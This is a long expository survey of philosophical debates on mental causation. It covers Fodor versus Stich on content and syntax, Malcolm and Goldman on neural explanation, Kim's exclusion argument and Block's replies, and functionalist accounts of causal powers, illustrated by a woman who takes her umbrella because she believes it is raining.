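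Stich still had an argument that content sorts mental states too coarsely. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it. Stich would too, but he would also believe it if he saw or heard the cat, and she would not, so their states differ in fat syntax although they have the same content. Good and bad reasoners can differ in a similar way. Jones and colleagues add that we readily ascribe the thought that a fat cat is on the mat to a child, a blind person and even another cat. Stich argued that if the mind responds only to syntax, its true laws will often have to distinguish between states that have the same content.

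Fodor and Stich therefore agreed that states with the same content can differ in syntax, but drew opposite conclusions. Fodor's seems more reasonable in most cases. If Keller and Stich were both allergic to cats, both would leave the room when the friend told them about the cat, and the content of their belief explains why. A psychologist who wants to predict which of them will notice a silent cat can cite Keller's blindness without attributing a different kind of belief to her. Egan (1989) went further, arguing that syntactic theories capture no generalisations that content-based theories miss, and that they seem unable to capture many regularities in behaviour.

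Fat syntax also has trouble with vagueness. Stich counted two states as the same if they had "basically the same pattern of causal connections", but he gave no rule for how much the patterns could differ. Short-sighted and long-sighted people, for example, differ in what makes them believe that there is a cat in the room. *Syntax, content and functionalism* argues that the syntactic theory shares the vagueness and dependence on an observer for which Stich criticised theories based on content.

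Stich ended his paper by assessing whether Fodor had met three conditions that Fodor himself had set for vindicating beliefs and desires. The states must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and what common sense says about them must be largely true. Stich granted only the second, and did so readily, since a state that psychologists pick out by its syntax surely has causal powers. But this establishes causal powers only for the vehicle that carries the content, and the vehicle would have them even if the content did nothing.

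### What keeps content and syntax in step

By the time he published *The Elm and the Expert* in 1994, Fodor had abandoned narrow content and held that a symbol's content is the information it carries, which consists in its causal or lawlike relations to things in the world. This widened the gap between content and syntax. As Brook and Stainton reconstruct the difficulty, if a mechanism can implement a content only by having a computational property that is sufficient for it, then Fodor's remark about ears and siblings implies that no mechanism can. Fodor replied that the property need not be sufficient. Looking like a dollar bill is not sufficient for being one, because there are forgeries, but the two go together very reliably because the police catch counterfeiters. Likewise, content and syntax need only go together reliably, in our world and in others with similar laws, and exceptions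 do no harm if they are rare and unsystematic. This is a good reply, since the laws of psychology already hold only when other things are equal.

Fodor had to show that the link between content and syntax is reliable. Oedipus had two symbols for one woman, which carried the same information but had different effects. Fodor answered that such cases must be rare, because people generally know the facts on which the success of their plans depends. Philosophers have also imagined a planet where the symbol that means water here means a different liquid. Fodor answered that no such planet exists or would exist under laws like ours.

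Brook and Stainton thought Fodor might be right on both counts, but complained that he had promised mechanisms like the police and had instead explained why none was needed. They compared this to crediting a mechanism with keeping elephants off Lake Ontario. They called it a fairly parochial failing, but it matters more for Fodor's larger argument, which claims that laws about content hold because mechanisms implement them. If content and syntax only happen to match, those laws hold by luck.

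For thoughts about rain, the obvious candidates for a mechanism are the woman's eyes and ears, and what she learned as a child about how rain looks and sounds. These mechanisms are at work now, as Fodor required, and that requirement was one reason he did not want to appeal to evolution. But these mechanisms are not computations on symbols. If they keep her symbol tied to rain, the mechanism that implements a law about rain-thoughts has to include them, and syntax is only part of it. Devitt's second test led to the same conclusion.

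Fodor had more trouble with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its head. A symbol that reliably goes with one also goes with the other, so this correlation doesn't settle which of them the symbol means. Fodor proposed looking at which sentences a person would accept. Nothing is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit, so someone who means "rabbit" and "front half of a rabbit" by two terms will never apply both to the same thing. But an ear is both part of a rabbit and part of its front half, so someone who meant "rabbit part" and "part of a rabbit's front half" by those terms would sometimes apply both.

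Brook and Stainton objected that a person's willingness to join two symbols is a fact about syntax, and that Fodor had not said what ensures that it matches the facts about rabbits. They are right that he needed something more. They suggest that rabbits and rabbit parts have different causal powers, so the symbol means whichever of them maintains the connection. This may not help much, because when someone sees a rabbit, light reaches her eyes from its visible parts, and these seem to be the cause at least as much as the whole rabbit is.

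Brook and Stainton also noticed that Fodor relied on two ideas of information. The first makes a symbol's content depend on what actually caused it, and the second, which Fodor preferred, makes it depend on what would cause it. His treatment of Oedipus works on the first idea because the same woman caused both symbols. The imaginary planet is not a problem for the second idea, since people on both planets would apply their symbol to either liquid, so its content would not differ. But the second idea would fit Oedipus only if a single disposition gave both his symbols the same content, and they could not find one. Fodor therefore still needed to explain Oedipus on the theory he held.

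He thought it was important to close such gaps because psychologists had no right to assume that intentional states exist if nobody could explain in non-intentional terms what it takes to have one. Brook and Stainton disagreed, arguing that beliefs and desires are so central to daily life and to science that we should accept them even if the explanation never comes. On that view, we could still say that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it was raining, but we could not yet cite the mechanism as proof that the content of her belief helped cause her to take it.

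## Whether a sufficient physical cause excludes the intentional one

Finding the mechanism might even weaken the case that the woman's belief has a causal role. Norman Malcolm argued in the 1960s that a complete neural explanation of what people do would leave nothing for their beliefs and desires to explain.

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, described a man who climbs a ladder because he wants to get his hat back from a roof. Malcolm then imagined a complete neurophysiological theory of bodily movement, with laws that link neural states to movements without reference to desires. He reasoned that if the man's neural state is sufficient for his movements up the ladder, the man would have made the same movements even if he had not wanted his hat, so his desire does not explain them.

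Malcolm compared this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. Turning the knob has no effect on the mechanism, so we can't say the man opened the door. Malcolm thought a complete neural theory would threaten the man's claim to have moved his own hand.

Malcolm also denied that neural laws could underlie our everyday explanations. These rely on principles such as the following: if a man wants his hat and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb, provided that nothing counts against it, such as a fear of heights or the thought that someone might take the ladder away. If nothing stood in his way and he still didn't climb, we would conclude that he didn't want the hat. Malcolm inferred that the principle is true a priori, because of what "want" means, and that no experiment could refute it. But scientists have to discover a law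 linking a neural state to a movement, and such a law could have been false.

For Malcolm, one law is more basic than another if the second depends on the first but not the other way round. Suppose going without food makes people hungry only when it starves their cells, and starved cells make people hungry whether or not they have eaten. The law about cells is then more basic. Malcolm argued that the principle about wants can't depend on a neural law in this way, because it would hold whatever the neural laws were.

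If Malcolm were right, Fodor could not say that a mechanism sustains the law connecting wants with actions. But Malcolm's principle states only what people will do if they have certain wants and beliefs. It is also true a priori that a working thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets too cold, since otherwise we wouldn't call it a working thermostat. A strip of metal that bends as it cools can still explain why the device on the wall is a working thermostat. Likewise, neural laws might explain why the man is a creature that has wants and acts on them.

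Malcolm drew the more drastic conclusion that if a complete neural theory were true, nobody would want or intend anything. He argued that no discovery could refute the principles about wants, so the theory would have to mean that they applied to nobody. Asserting something is an intentional act, so nobody could consistently assert that the theory was true. In a postscript, however, he admitted that he had not proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hoped that his paper would provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility.

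### Goldman's reply

Alvin Goldman offered such a defence in 1969. He accepted that a desire can cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it, except where a second cause would have produced the movement anyway. But he denied that a sufficient neural state makes the desire unnecessary. Suppose it is a law of nature that people are in neural state N when, and only when, they want their hats back. If the man had not wanted his hat, he would not have been in N, and so he would have stayed on the ground. The desire is therefore necessary for the climb even though N is sufficient for it. The mechanism in the door is different because it would have opened the door whatever the man did.

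Malcolm had considered and rejected two theories that allow a similar reply. Identity theorists hold that the intention to climb is the neural state, and epiphenomenalists hold that the neural state causes both the intention and the climb. Both can say that without the intention there would have been no climb. Malcolm rejected the identity theory because he thought it meaningless to try to discover whether an intention is located in the brain. He objected that epiphenomenalism would allow a world in which people always did what they intended not to do.

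Goldman refuted Malcolm's inference from "the neural state is sufficient" to "he would have climbed anyway", but he did not show that the desire helps to cause the climb, so his reply does not rule out epiphenomenalism. The climb could depend on the desire even if the desire did not cause it, just as tall parents' height goes with their children's height without causing it.

### One event with two explanations

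Twenty years later, Jaegwon Kim returned to the dispute in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), where he called the situation that Goldman had described "inherently unstable". If the desire and the neural state are each sufficient for the climb, the climb seems to have one cause too many. If we answer that the two always occur together by law, then the more we rely on that law, the less plausible it is that we have two independent explanations. The desire and the neural state might even be two parts of a single sufficient cause. Kim also thought that a desire would have to work through the chain of neural events, because he found it incredible that it could act on the muscles directly, as if by telekinesis. He concluded that we need to know how the desire and the neural state are related, and that either they are identical or one depends on the other.

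Kim generalised this into the principle of explanatory exclusion, which says that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. A wet road and worn tyres can both explain a crash, since each explanation is incomplete. The man's desire can also explain his climb, as long as that explanation depends on the neural one. The principle depends on what "complete" and "independent" mean, and *Kim on Causal Exclusion* notes that Kim thought examples and partial explanations of the principle were enough for a working understanding.

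Kim based the principle on what he called explanatory realism, the view that a causal explanation is correct only if what it cites is a cause. As Moore (2016) recounts in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, Kim at first thought that a mental event could count as a cause because it depended on a physical one, but later dismissed this as "an empty verbal ploy". Moore argues that we should treat explanations the same way, so that a complete physical explanation makes even the explanations that depend on it dispensable. This seems too strong, because Moore counts two explanations as different whenever they differ in meaning. By that standard, "the salt dissolved because it was in H2O" would make "the salt dissolved because it was in water" dispensable, although both cite the same cause.

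### The exclusion argument

Kim's later argument concerns causes rather than explanations. Let M be the property of believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry, and let P be the neural property on which M supervenes in the woman with the umbrella. A moment later she has M*, the intention to take the umbrella. M* supervenes on P*, a neural property that sets her arm in motion. The argument then runs as follows:

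1. M causes M*. (Kim assumes this in order to refute it.)
2. M* supervenes on P*, so M can cause M* only by causing P*.
3. P* has a sufficient physical cause, namely P.
4. M is distinct from P.
5. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that occurs at the same time as that cause also causes the event, unless the event is a genuine case of overdetermination.
6. P* is not a genuine case of overdetermination.
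7. Therefore M does not cause P*, and so it does not cause M* either.

Premise 2 relies on supervenience, which implies that the woman cannot form a new intention without changing physically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains that physicalists support premise 3 by appealing to conservation laws in physics and to neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to neural causes. Premise 3 leaves open whether P* also has non-physical causes, because ruling them out would assume that M is not a cause of P*.

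Premise 5 mentions timing because one sufficient cause can lead to another. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, credits Goldman with the point that a desire can cause an action that also has a sufficient neural cause, provided that both belong to one causal chain. This point does not apply to M, because M occurs at the same time as P. The premise also has to exclude partial causes, since otherwise M could still be a cause without being a sufficient one. In Weslake's view, most causes in science are sufficient only in the circumstances.

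Each of the main ways of avoiding the conclusion, or of living with it, involves denying a particular premise.

| Position | What its defenders deny | What they say about the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | That M causes M* (premise 1) | Her belief and desire cause nothing |
| Autonomy of the mental | That M must cause P* to cause M* (premise 2) | Her belief and desire cause her intention, but only physical events move her arm |
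| Interactionist dualism | That P* has a sufficient physical cause (premise 3) | Neural events alone would not have moved her arm |
| Reductionism | That M is distinct from P (premise 4) | Her belief and desire are a neural property and cause whatever it causes |
| Compatibilism | That a sufficient cause excludes others (premise 5) | M and P both cause the movement and do not compete |
| Overdetermination | That P* is not overdetermined (premise 6) | M and P are each sufficient for the movement |

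Kim favoured reductionism about beliefs and desires. Philosophers who think that M is distinct from P, but accept that everything mental depends on the physical, usually deny premise 5 or premise 6.

### Whether M and P compete

In a standard case of overdetermination, someone drops a lit match into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the house, and either would have been enough to burn it down. It would be extraordinary if every human action involved such a coincidence. But M supervenes on P, so the two do not occur together by chance. One can therefore hold that both are sufficient causes of P* without positing a coincidence in every action.

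Kim raised a different objection in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He imagined a world without P that is otherwise as much like ours as possible. If M is a sufficient cause in its own right, he argued, M would still cause P* in that world, so a physical event would lack a sufficient physical cause.

Block replied that a world with M but no physical base for it may not be the closest world without P. On some accounts of supervenience, such a world is impossible. Even if it is possible, M could have had a different base. Block's example is Cain strangling Abel. If both men had spent ten years eating food made of different molecules, their bodies would have contained mostly different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel and Abel would still have died. Similarly, if P had not occurred in the woman's brain, a slightly different neural state might have realised the same belief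 and desire and moved her arm. Kim had assumed that no alternative base was available, and Block thought Kim needed to give a reason for treating such a world as the closest.

This is a good answer to the charge that overdetermination breaks the laws of physics. It does not show that M causes anything, because in Block's alternative world another physical state is sufficient for the movement. Kim could ask the same question about that state.

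Kim often asked what causal work is left for M to do if P does all of it. Block objected that we can't add up causal work like this. If there are causal laws at several levels, each can specify a sufficient cause of the same event without any work being done twice. When a crowd brings down a footbridge, for example, the load on the bridge is not the weight of the crowd plus the weights of all the people in it. The example supports Block's point about addition, but Kim could also use it to argue that M should be identical with P, just as the weight of the crowd is identical with the combined weight of its members.

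Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, argues that Block confuses ways of describing the world with layers of causation in it. Holubenko holds that there are no causal laws at different levels, only different ways of describing one reality. Block does assume laws at several levels without arguing for them. But Holubenko's view still allows "she believed it was raining" to describe a real cause. This raises again the question Davidson's critics asked, whether such a description explains the effect or only picks out its cause.

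Philosophers are still looking for a way to accept both causes. In *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, Bennett (2024) examines the proposal that a higher-level phenomenon and its base can cause the same effect without overdetermining it because they literally share causal powers. She argues that the proposal's virtues come with a drawback.

Others have tested premise 5 against interventionism, the view that causes are, roughly, things we could change in order to change their effects. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest interventionist version of Kim's argument and propose a way to overcome it. Weslake argues that the best formulation of interventionism makes the exclusion principle false, but that this exposes a weakness in interventionism. He also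 points out that nearly everyone in the debate assumes that the physical state sufficient for the behaviour is also sufficient for the mental state. If the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings, a brain state could be sufficient for the movement of her arm without being sufficient for a belief with that content.

### Whether causal powers drain away

Block's best-known objection is that premise 5 would exclude neural causes as well as mental ones. If P excludes M because M supervenes on P, then whatever P supervenes on should exclude P. The woman's neural properties supervene on the biochemical properties of her brain, which supervene on its atomic properties, and so on down to the properties of elementary particles. Block argued that all causal powers would then drain away to the lowest level of physics, and neither her neurons nor her beliefs would move her arm.

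There may be no lowest level. The physicist Hans Dehmelt suggested that matter might divide without end, and Block regarded the question as open. If it does, and each level takes causal power from the one above, then nothing causes anything. Block imagined a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, because physicists haven't settled whether there is a lowest level. No court should accept this argument, and Block concluded that the exclusion principle is at fault.

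Block rejected the objection that endless division is just another wild possibility that would threaten any belief about causes. He considered it a serious hypothesis, unlike the sceptical fantasy that the world came into existence five seconds ago, complete with misleading evidence of a past. That fantasy would make our evidence that cancer kills worthless, but doctors who learned that matter had no smallest parts would go on collecting evidence about cancer as before. Block's own objection is also troubling if physics has a lowest level, since few people would agree that only elementary particles cause anything. Weslake likewise thinks that if exclusion is a problem for mental properties, it is also a problem for the properties studied in biology and neuroscience.

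Kim wanted to allow that neurons cause things. Loewer (2009) observes in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* that Kim seems to count chemistry, and perhaps neurophysiology and biology, as physical. Kim therefore needed a reason why causal power should drain from the mental property to its physical base, P, but no further.

Kim's reason begins with a distinction between levels and orders. In the passages Block quotes, Kim assigned a property to a level according to the size of the things that have it. People are at one level, their cells at a lower one and their molecules at a lower one still. Orders rank different properties of the same thing. Kim's example was Socrates' goodness, which supervenes on his honesty, courage and other virtues. The goodness and the virtues are of different orders but at the same level, since they all belong to Socrates. M and P are also at the same level,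 because both are properties of the woman. So when P excludes M, causal power does not pass from her to her cells.

This prevents a person from losing her causal powers to her parts, but one of her properties could still exclude another. Her brain has biochemical and atomic properties as well as neural ones. Kim's definition puts all of these at the same level, so Block could ask why the atomic properties do not exclude the neural ones. Kim acknowledged that a problem remained within levels.

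To solve it, he appealed to what he called micro-based properties. An object has such a property if it consists entirely of non-overlapping parts a₁, …, aₙ, where each part has a certain property, P₁(a₁), …, Pₙ(aₙ), and the parts stand in a certain relation, R(a₁, …, aₙ). Being a water molecule, for example, is having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom as parts, bonded in a certain way. A water molecule can do things that none of its atoms can do alone. But being a water molecule does not compete with having atoms arranged in that way, because these are the same property. If neural properties are micro-based, they are identical with arrangements of smaller parts, so their causal powers do not drain away to a lower level.

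Block answered that many properties can be realized by more than one physical structure. Diamond and glass are both rigid, though only diamond is a crystal. The law of conservation of angular momentum, which explains why a bicycle turns when its rider leans, applies to both kinds of rigid body. Rigidity can't be identical with each of two different arrangements of molecules, so by Kim's reasoning the arrangements should exclude rigidity as a cause.

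Kim usually responded to such cases by splitting the higher-level property in two. He expected that if Martians had brains with very different wiring, "pain" would not name a single scientific kind in humans and Martians. This is plausible if random sharp pains make humans but not Martians anxious. It is much less plausible for rigidity, because diamond and glass obey the same law of motion as long as they stay rigid. Kim could say that there are two laws, one for each material, but Block saw no justification for this except that it would save the exclusion principle.

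The neural properties that Kim wanted to protect may also be made up of different molecules in different brains. Block imagined a brain that was the mirror image of a normal one. Its molecules would be chemically different, and a melatonin pill might affect it differently, but internally it would follow the same neurological laws. If a neural property P can occur in both brains, it is not identical with either arrangement of molecules, and Kim's principle would exclude P as a cause just as it excludes the mental property M.

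Kim's answer therefore stops the draining only where a higher-level property is identical with a single arrangement of parts. Elsewhere, he must either split properties such as rigidity and P or allow that a property can be a cause even though it is distinct from the arrangements that underlie it. Splitting them would mean giving up laws that work well. Allowing them to be causes seems better, but then he can't rule out M as a cause merely because it is distinct from P.

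This defeats the exclusion argument as a general proof that mental properties cause nothing, but it does not show that M causes the woman to take her umbrella. Rigidity counts as a cause because of a law about how rigid bodies move. M needs a similar law, and it faces a difficulty that rigidity does not. If functionalists are right, M is a role property, and part of that role is making people reach for umbrellas.

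## Whether a functional property has causal powers of its own

Rigidity is a poor model for M anyway. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), Block suggested on Kim's behalf that the general laws of mechanics concern ideal rigidity, which a body has if all its points stay at constant distances from one another. This definition is purely geometrical and leaves out what rigid bodies cause. As a role property, M is more like a sleeping pill's property of inducing sleep.

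### Dormitivity

Molière made fun of doctors who thought they could explain why opium puts people to sleep by citing its "dormitive virtue". Philosophers now use "dormitivity" for the property of having some property or other that causes sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both have it, although they are chemically different and cause sleep in different ways. In symbols:

x is dormitive if and only if ∃G (G causes sleep, and x has G).

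Here "∃G" means "there is a property G such that". Dormitivity is a second-order property, because having it consists in having another property. Its realisers are the chemical properties that cause sleep. As Block notes in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, we could also call the chemical structure itself dormitive, meaning that it causes sleep. But we need the second-order property to describe the pill, because the pill has the structure and is not identical with it. Functionalists likewise need second-order properties, because they want to ascribe a belief to the woman and not to a property of her brain.

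David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, states the general form of such a definition:

A functional property M is the property of having some first-order property F such that being in state I causes one to have F, and having F causes one to go into state O.

For the woman with the umbrella, I includes hearing drumming on the window and O includes reaching for an umbrella. Her neural property P fits the definition. Her husband also hears the drumming and reaches for an umbrella, but in his brain a different neural property, Q, fits it. They both have M, although she lacks Q and he lacks P. Gabriel Segal, quoted in Hannikainen's *Questioning the Causal Inheritance Principle* (2010), says that a belief such as the belief that Barcelona is beautiful is very unlikely to have the same physical realisation in different people.

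Block argued in *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990) that a second-order property does not produce the effects that define it. When a patient takes diazepam and falls asleep, the drug's chemistry puts her to sleep by acting on her brain. Its dormitivity seems to contribute nothing further, because being dormitive just is having some chemistry that does this. We also don't need a law of nature to connect dormitivity with sleep, since the definition already connects them. Beakley (2002), in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*, adds that Block thought it unacceptable to say that the effect is overdetermined by two causes.

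By the same reasoning, P moves the woman's hand and Q moves her husband's, while M is only the property of having something that moves hands in this way. This also supports Malcolm's view that the law Fodor appealed to, which links wants to actions, is not a discovery.

### Effects outside the definition

Block's argument concerns only the effects that define a property, so dormitivity might still cause something else. Suppose a sleeping pill gives someone cancer. If drug-induced sleep is carcinogenic, dormitivity could cause the cancer only by causing the sleep, so if it doesn't cause the sleep, it doesn't cause the cancer either. If the drug instead damages cells through a reaction unconnected with sleep, its chemistry causes the cancer, and a different sleeping pill may be harmless.

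A nurse might also lock the pills away because they are dormitive, and she would do so whether they contained secobarbital or diazepam. This makes the example look more promising, but the pills have this effect only because she believes something about them. Using the example to show that beliefs cause behaviour would therefore assume that they do.

M has the same difficulty. If the woman later leaves her umbrella on a bus, M leads to the loss only through her having taken it. Her thoughts about the rain use a little glucose, but the amount depends on P. A functionalist could also define M only by its effects on other mental states, such as the belief that the steps are slippery. M would then lead to her taking the umbrella through those states, but by Block's argument it would not produce those states.

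### Whether counterfactuals help

Rellihan (2024) writes in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that Block thought functionalists could avoid the problem by adopting a counterfactual theory of causal relevance. On the simplest such theory, a property is relevant to an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. M passes this test in both cases, because neither the woman nor her husband would have taken an umbrella without M.

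But dormitivity also passes, which suggests that the test is too easy. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, gives an example. She defines a "letter-maker" as something in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically causes a letter to appear on the screen. While she is writing, her cat Fang stands on the "k" key, and a "k" appears. If Fang had not been a letter-maker then, no "k" would have appeared. Yet the letter surely appeared because his paw was pressing the key, and his being a letter-maker was not a further reason.

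Beebee is fairly confident that somebody has a good answer to the exclusion argument, but thinks this problem would remain. She also distinguishes it from the problem Rupert discusses in *Functionalism, mental causation, and the problem of metaphysically necessary effects*, which is that causes and effects normally go together contingently, whereas a property that consists partly in causing something seems to guarantee that effect. Functionalists can reduce Rupert's problem by defining M by what it typically causes, so that a woman can have M and still faint before she reaches the umbrella. This does not help with Beebee's problem, because Fang's state also produces letters only typically.

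A stricter counterfactual theory might exclude letter-makers. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, requires that we be able to set a cause and its effect independently. Rellihan argues that role properties fail this test, because whether someone has such a property depends partly on its effects. If so, Block's solution works only on theories that are too permissive.

### Inheriting the realiser's powers

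Kim gave M causal powers in a different way. On his causal inheritance principle, each instance of M has exactly the same causal powers as the property that realises it on that occasion. The woman's instance of M therefore has all the powers of P, including the power to move her hand, and her husband's has all the powers of Q. Since M adds no powers of its own, it does not compete with P as a cause of her hand's movement.

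Jürgen Schröder objected that the word "inheritance" implies an heir distinct from the testator. For example, a policeman can't inherit Jones's fortune if he is Jones. Bliss and Fernández (2008), in *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*, reply that Schröder has confused playing a causal role, which is a property of P, with having some property that plays that role, which is a property of the person who has P. Kim meant the second by M.

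Bliss and Fernández think that functionalists have to give something up whichever way they define M. If M is the property that plays the role, it can move a hand as easily as any other physical property can, but the woman and her husband don't share it, because it is P in her and Q in him. If M is the property of having some property that plays the role, the couple do share it, but it is hard to see how it could move anything.

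Hannikainen objects that the principle gives M too many powers. Suppose someone speeds home and skids on an icy road. Speeding home is one way of driving home, but the car skids because the driver is speeding, and merely driving home would not have the same power. One could reply that this particular drive home was a case of speeding, so it had the power to make the car skid. Hannikainen answers that this is true of the event, but the question was which of its properties mattered. Similarly, if studying a word list burns fifty extra calories, the neural activity explains this better than the fact that the student is memorising words.

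This is a good objection if M and P are distinct properties. Kim could reply that they are not, because the principle is part of his larger plan to reduce M to P.

### Reducing a belief in three steps

Kim's standard example of reduction is the gene. The first step is to define being a gene by its role, which is to encode and transmit genetic information. The second is to find what plays this role, which biologists found is DNA. The third is to explain how DNA plays it.

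We can apply the same steps to the woman's belief and desire. We first define M by its causes and effects. Neuroscientists then discover that P plays this role in her brain. Finally, they explain how the drumming produces P and how P sends signals to her arm. They would have to repeat the second and third steps for her husband, and would find Q and perhaps a different mechanism.

In a passage that Block quotes, Kim argued that this entitles us to identify M with P. He reasoned that M is the property of having some property that meets a certain specification, and P meets it, so M is the property of having P, which is just P. Block points out that this is a contradiction on its natural reading, because a second-order property can't be identical with a first-order one. In the example of the couple, the same reasoning would show that M is also identical with Q, and therefore that P is identical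 with Q, which is false.

Block thinks the passage is misleading. As he describes Kim's position in his 1996 paper, when different physical states play the role of pain in different creatures, those creatures share only the concept of pain. On this view, "believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry" is one description that applies to the woman because she has P and to her husband because he has Q. It does not pick out a further property M. This avoids Block's problem about dormitivity, since P and Q are ordinary physical properties that can cause hands to move. But it means that the woman and her husband do not share the property that moves her hand.

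### Whether belief is still one kind

Kim accepted this consequence for pain. Rellihan quotes his admission that "pain as a kind does not survive multiple local reduction". By a kind, Kim meant a property that supports generalisations, so that what we learn about some instances gives us reason to expect the same of others.

Block explains Kim's argument with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, and doctors know of no exceptions. Since all these people have arthritis, it is also true that each of them has arthritis or lupus. But this is no evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, because none of the patients had it. "Having arthritis or lupus" therefore does not name a kind. Kim thought that pain was like this. If pain has many possible realisers, then by the laws of nature a creature is in pain exactly when it has one or another of them. So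 if that mixed collection of realisers is not a kind, pain is not a kind either.

The same would be true of M. Suppose psychologists study people with P and find that they tend to remember the drumming for weeks. On Kim's view, this finding gives no reason to expect the same of people with Q. The psychologists could still say that everyone with M tends to reach for an umbrella, but only because M is defined that way.

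Kim hoped to save psychology by restricting it to kinds such as human pain, provided that human pain has only one realiser. If it has several, the kind might have to be narrowed to one person's pain, or even to one person's pain at one moment. If Segal is right about how much the realisers of beliefs vary, kinds of belief might need to be narrowed that far almost immediately. An explanation that covers only one woman's belief this morning would tell us what made her move her hand, but not why her husband moved his.

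### Block's reply

Block thinks Kim exaggerated how different the realisers are likely to be. The laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but nothing that simple can in the real world. There may be many ways to make a thinker, but the thinkers will probably have more in common than their ability to think.

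Natural selection, learning and design make realisers even more alike in some respects. Eyes have evolved more than once, and they all need a transparent material to let in light. Children learn fractions in different ways but end up understanding much the same thing. Block therefore distinguishes properties that result from such processes, within the limits set by nature, from properties that are peculiar to a realiser. He expects many realisers to share properties of the first sort, and far fewer to share those of the second.

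Block's example of the first sort comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and Shepard found that the probability of its doing so falls roughly exponentially as the stimuli become less alike. He found this pattern for colours in pigeons and for Morse code in people. He also showed that, on simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the pattern into it. Block would expect to find it in the next evolved creature we studied, whatever its brain was made of.

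An example of the second sort comes from pilots in the Second World War. When they flew in unpressurised planes, the air in their sinuses expanded, and some felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, and a creature whose pain had a different physical basis would probably not experience it.

Block concludes that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree, so pain can be a kind for some purposes and much less of one for others. The same seems plausible for M. Both the woman and her husband learned as children that umbrellas keep off rain, and natural selection presumably favoured creatures that use what they learn to get what they want. If psychologists find that people like her look for a hood when they can't find an umbrella, they can reasonably expect her husband to do the same, even though this is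 not in the definition. They have much less reason to expect both brains to respond to a drug in the same way.

This is a convincing defence of psychology as a general science, but it doesn't give M any causal power. Block himself makes this point with pens. Designers give pens a set of features that go together, so we can predict that the next pen won't dissolve in its own ink, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. Being a kind is a matter of degree, and he doubts that causal efficacy can come in degrees.

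### Having some of the realiser's powers

The philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson argued that M has causal powers without being identical to P. On their subset view, M's causal powers are some but not all of the powers of whatever realises it. This also answers Hannikainen's objection, since M need not have every power that P has.

Suppose an electrode at one site in the brain detects P but not Q, and an electrode at another site detects Q but not P. The table compares the powers M would have on Kim's inheritance principle with those it would have on the subset view.

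| Power | P | Q | M in the woman, on inheritance | M in her husband, on inheritance | M in both, on the subset view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To move a hand to an umbrella | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To prompt a "yes" to "Is it raining?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To trigger the first electrode | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| To trigger the second electrode | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

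On the subset view, husband and wife share a property, M, which has the same powers in each of them and is distinct from both P and Q. When the wife reaches for her umbrella, both M and P have the power to move her hand, so they are not rival causes.

Gualtiero Piccinini, who found the subset view attractive, asked Kim by email whether it was a real alternative to reduction. Kim replied that the view was an attempt to solve a substantive problem by definition, and Piccinini published the reply in *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*. If P realises M only when M's powers are among P's, we have to show that M has some of P's powers before we can say that P realises it. The powers that matter are powers to cause physical events, and whether a mental property has those was the original question, so Kim thought we were back where we started, "in a small circle". He also thought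 that the view, as Piccinini defined it, was a form of reductionism.

Alex Skiles, who commented on the exchange, thought this a little unfair. He took Shoemaker and Wilson to be defending the conditional claim that if mental properties cause physical events, those events need not be overdetermined. This seems to mean that the view can answer the exclusion argument without proving that M causes anything. Skiles himself complained that the view's defenders had not said enough about when two distinct properties have the same power. Derk Pereboom, for example, holds that M's powers are wholly constituted by P's but not identical with any of them.

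Baysan (2016), in *An Argument for Power Inheritance*, tries to reach the subset claim without assuming that it solves the problem of mental causation. He starts from the idea that properties don't literally do things, but the objects that have them do. Being knife-shaped doesn't cut bread, though a knife does. His argument has two premises:

1. If P realises M, then by the laws of nature everything that has P also has M.
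2. A property has a causal power if and only if, by the laws of nature, everything that has the property has that power.

The second premise mentions laws to rule out coincidences. If the only yellow thing left in the world were a mustard bottle, being yellow would still not include the power to squirt mustard. Suppose M includes the power to move a hand to an umbrella. Everything with M then has this power, and everything with P has M, so everything with P has it too. Every power of M is therefore also a power of P.

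The argument is valid, but its second premise sets a low standard for having a power. Dormitivity meets it because every dormitive pill has the power to cause sleep, yet Block's objection was that dormitivity plays no part in causing sleep. Baysan recognises that a property with no causal powers could meet the standard if everything that had the property shared some power for another reason, so he restricts the premise to properties that have causal powers. His argument therefore shows where M's powers come from if it has any, which is as much as Skiles claimed for the subset view.

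Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, holds functional properties to a higher standard. He thinks a property contributes causally by grounding the dispositions of whatever has it, that is, by making that thing disposed to act as it does. P can ground the woman's disposition to reach for an umbrella, but M can't, because M is itself a disposition that P grounds.

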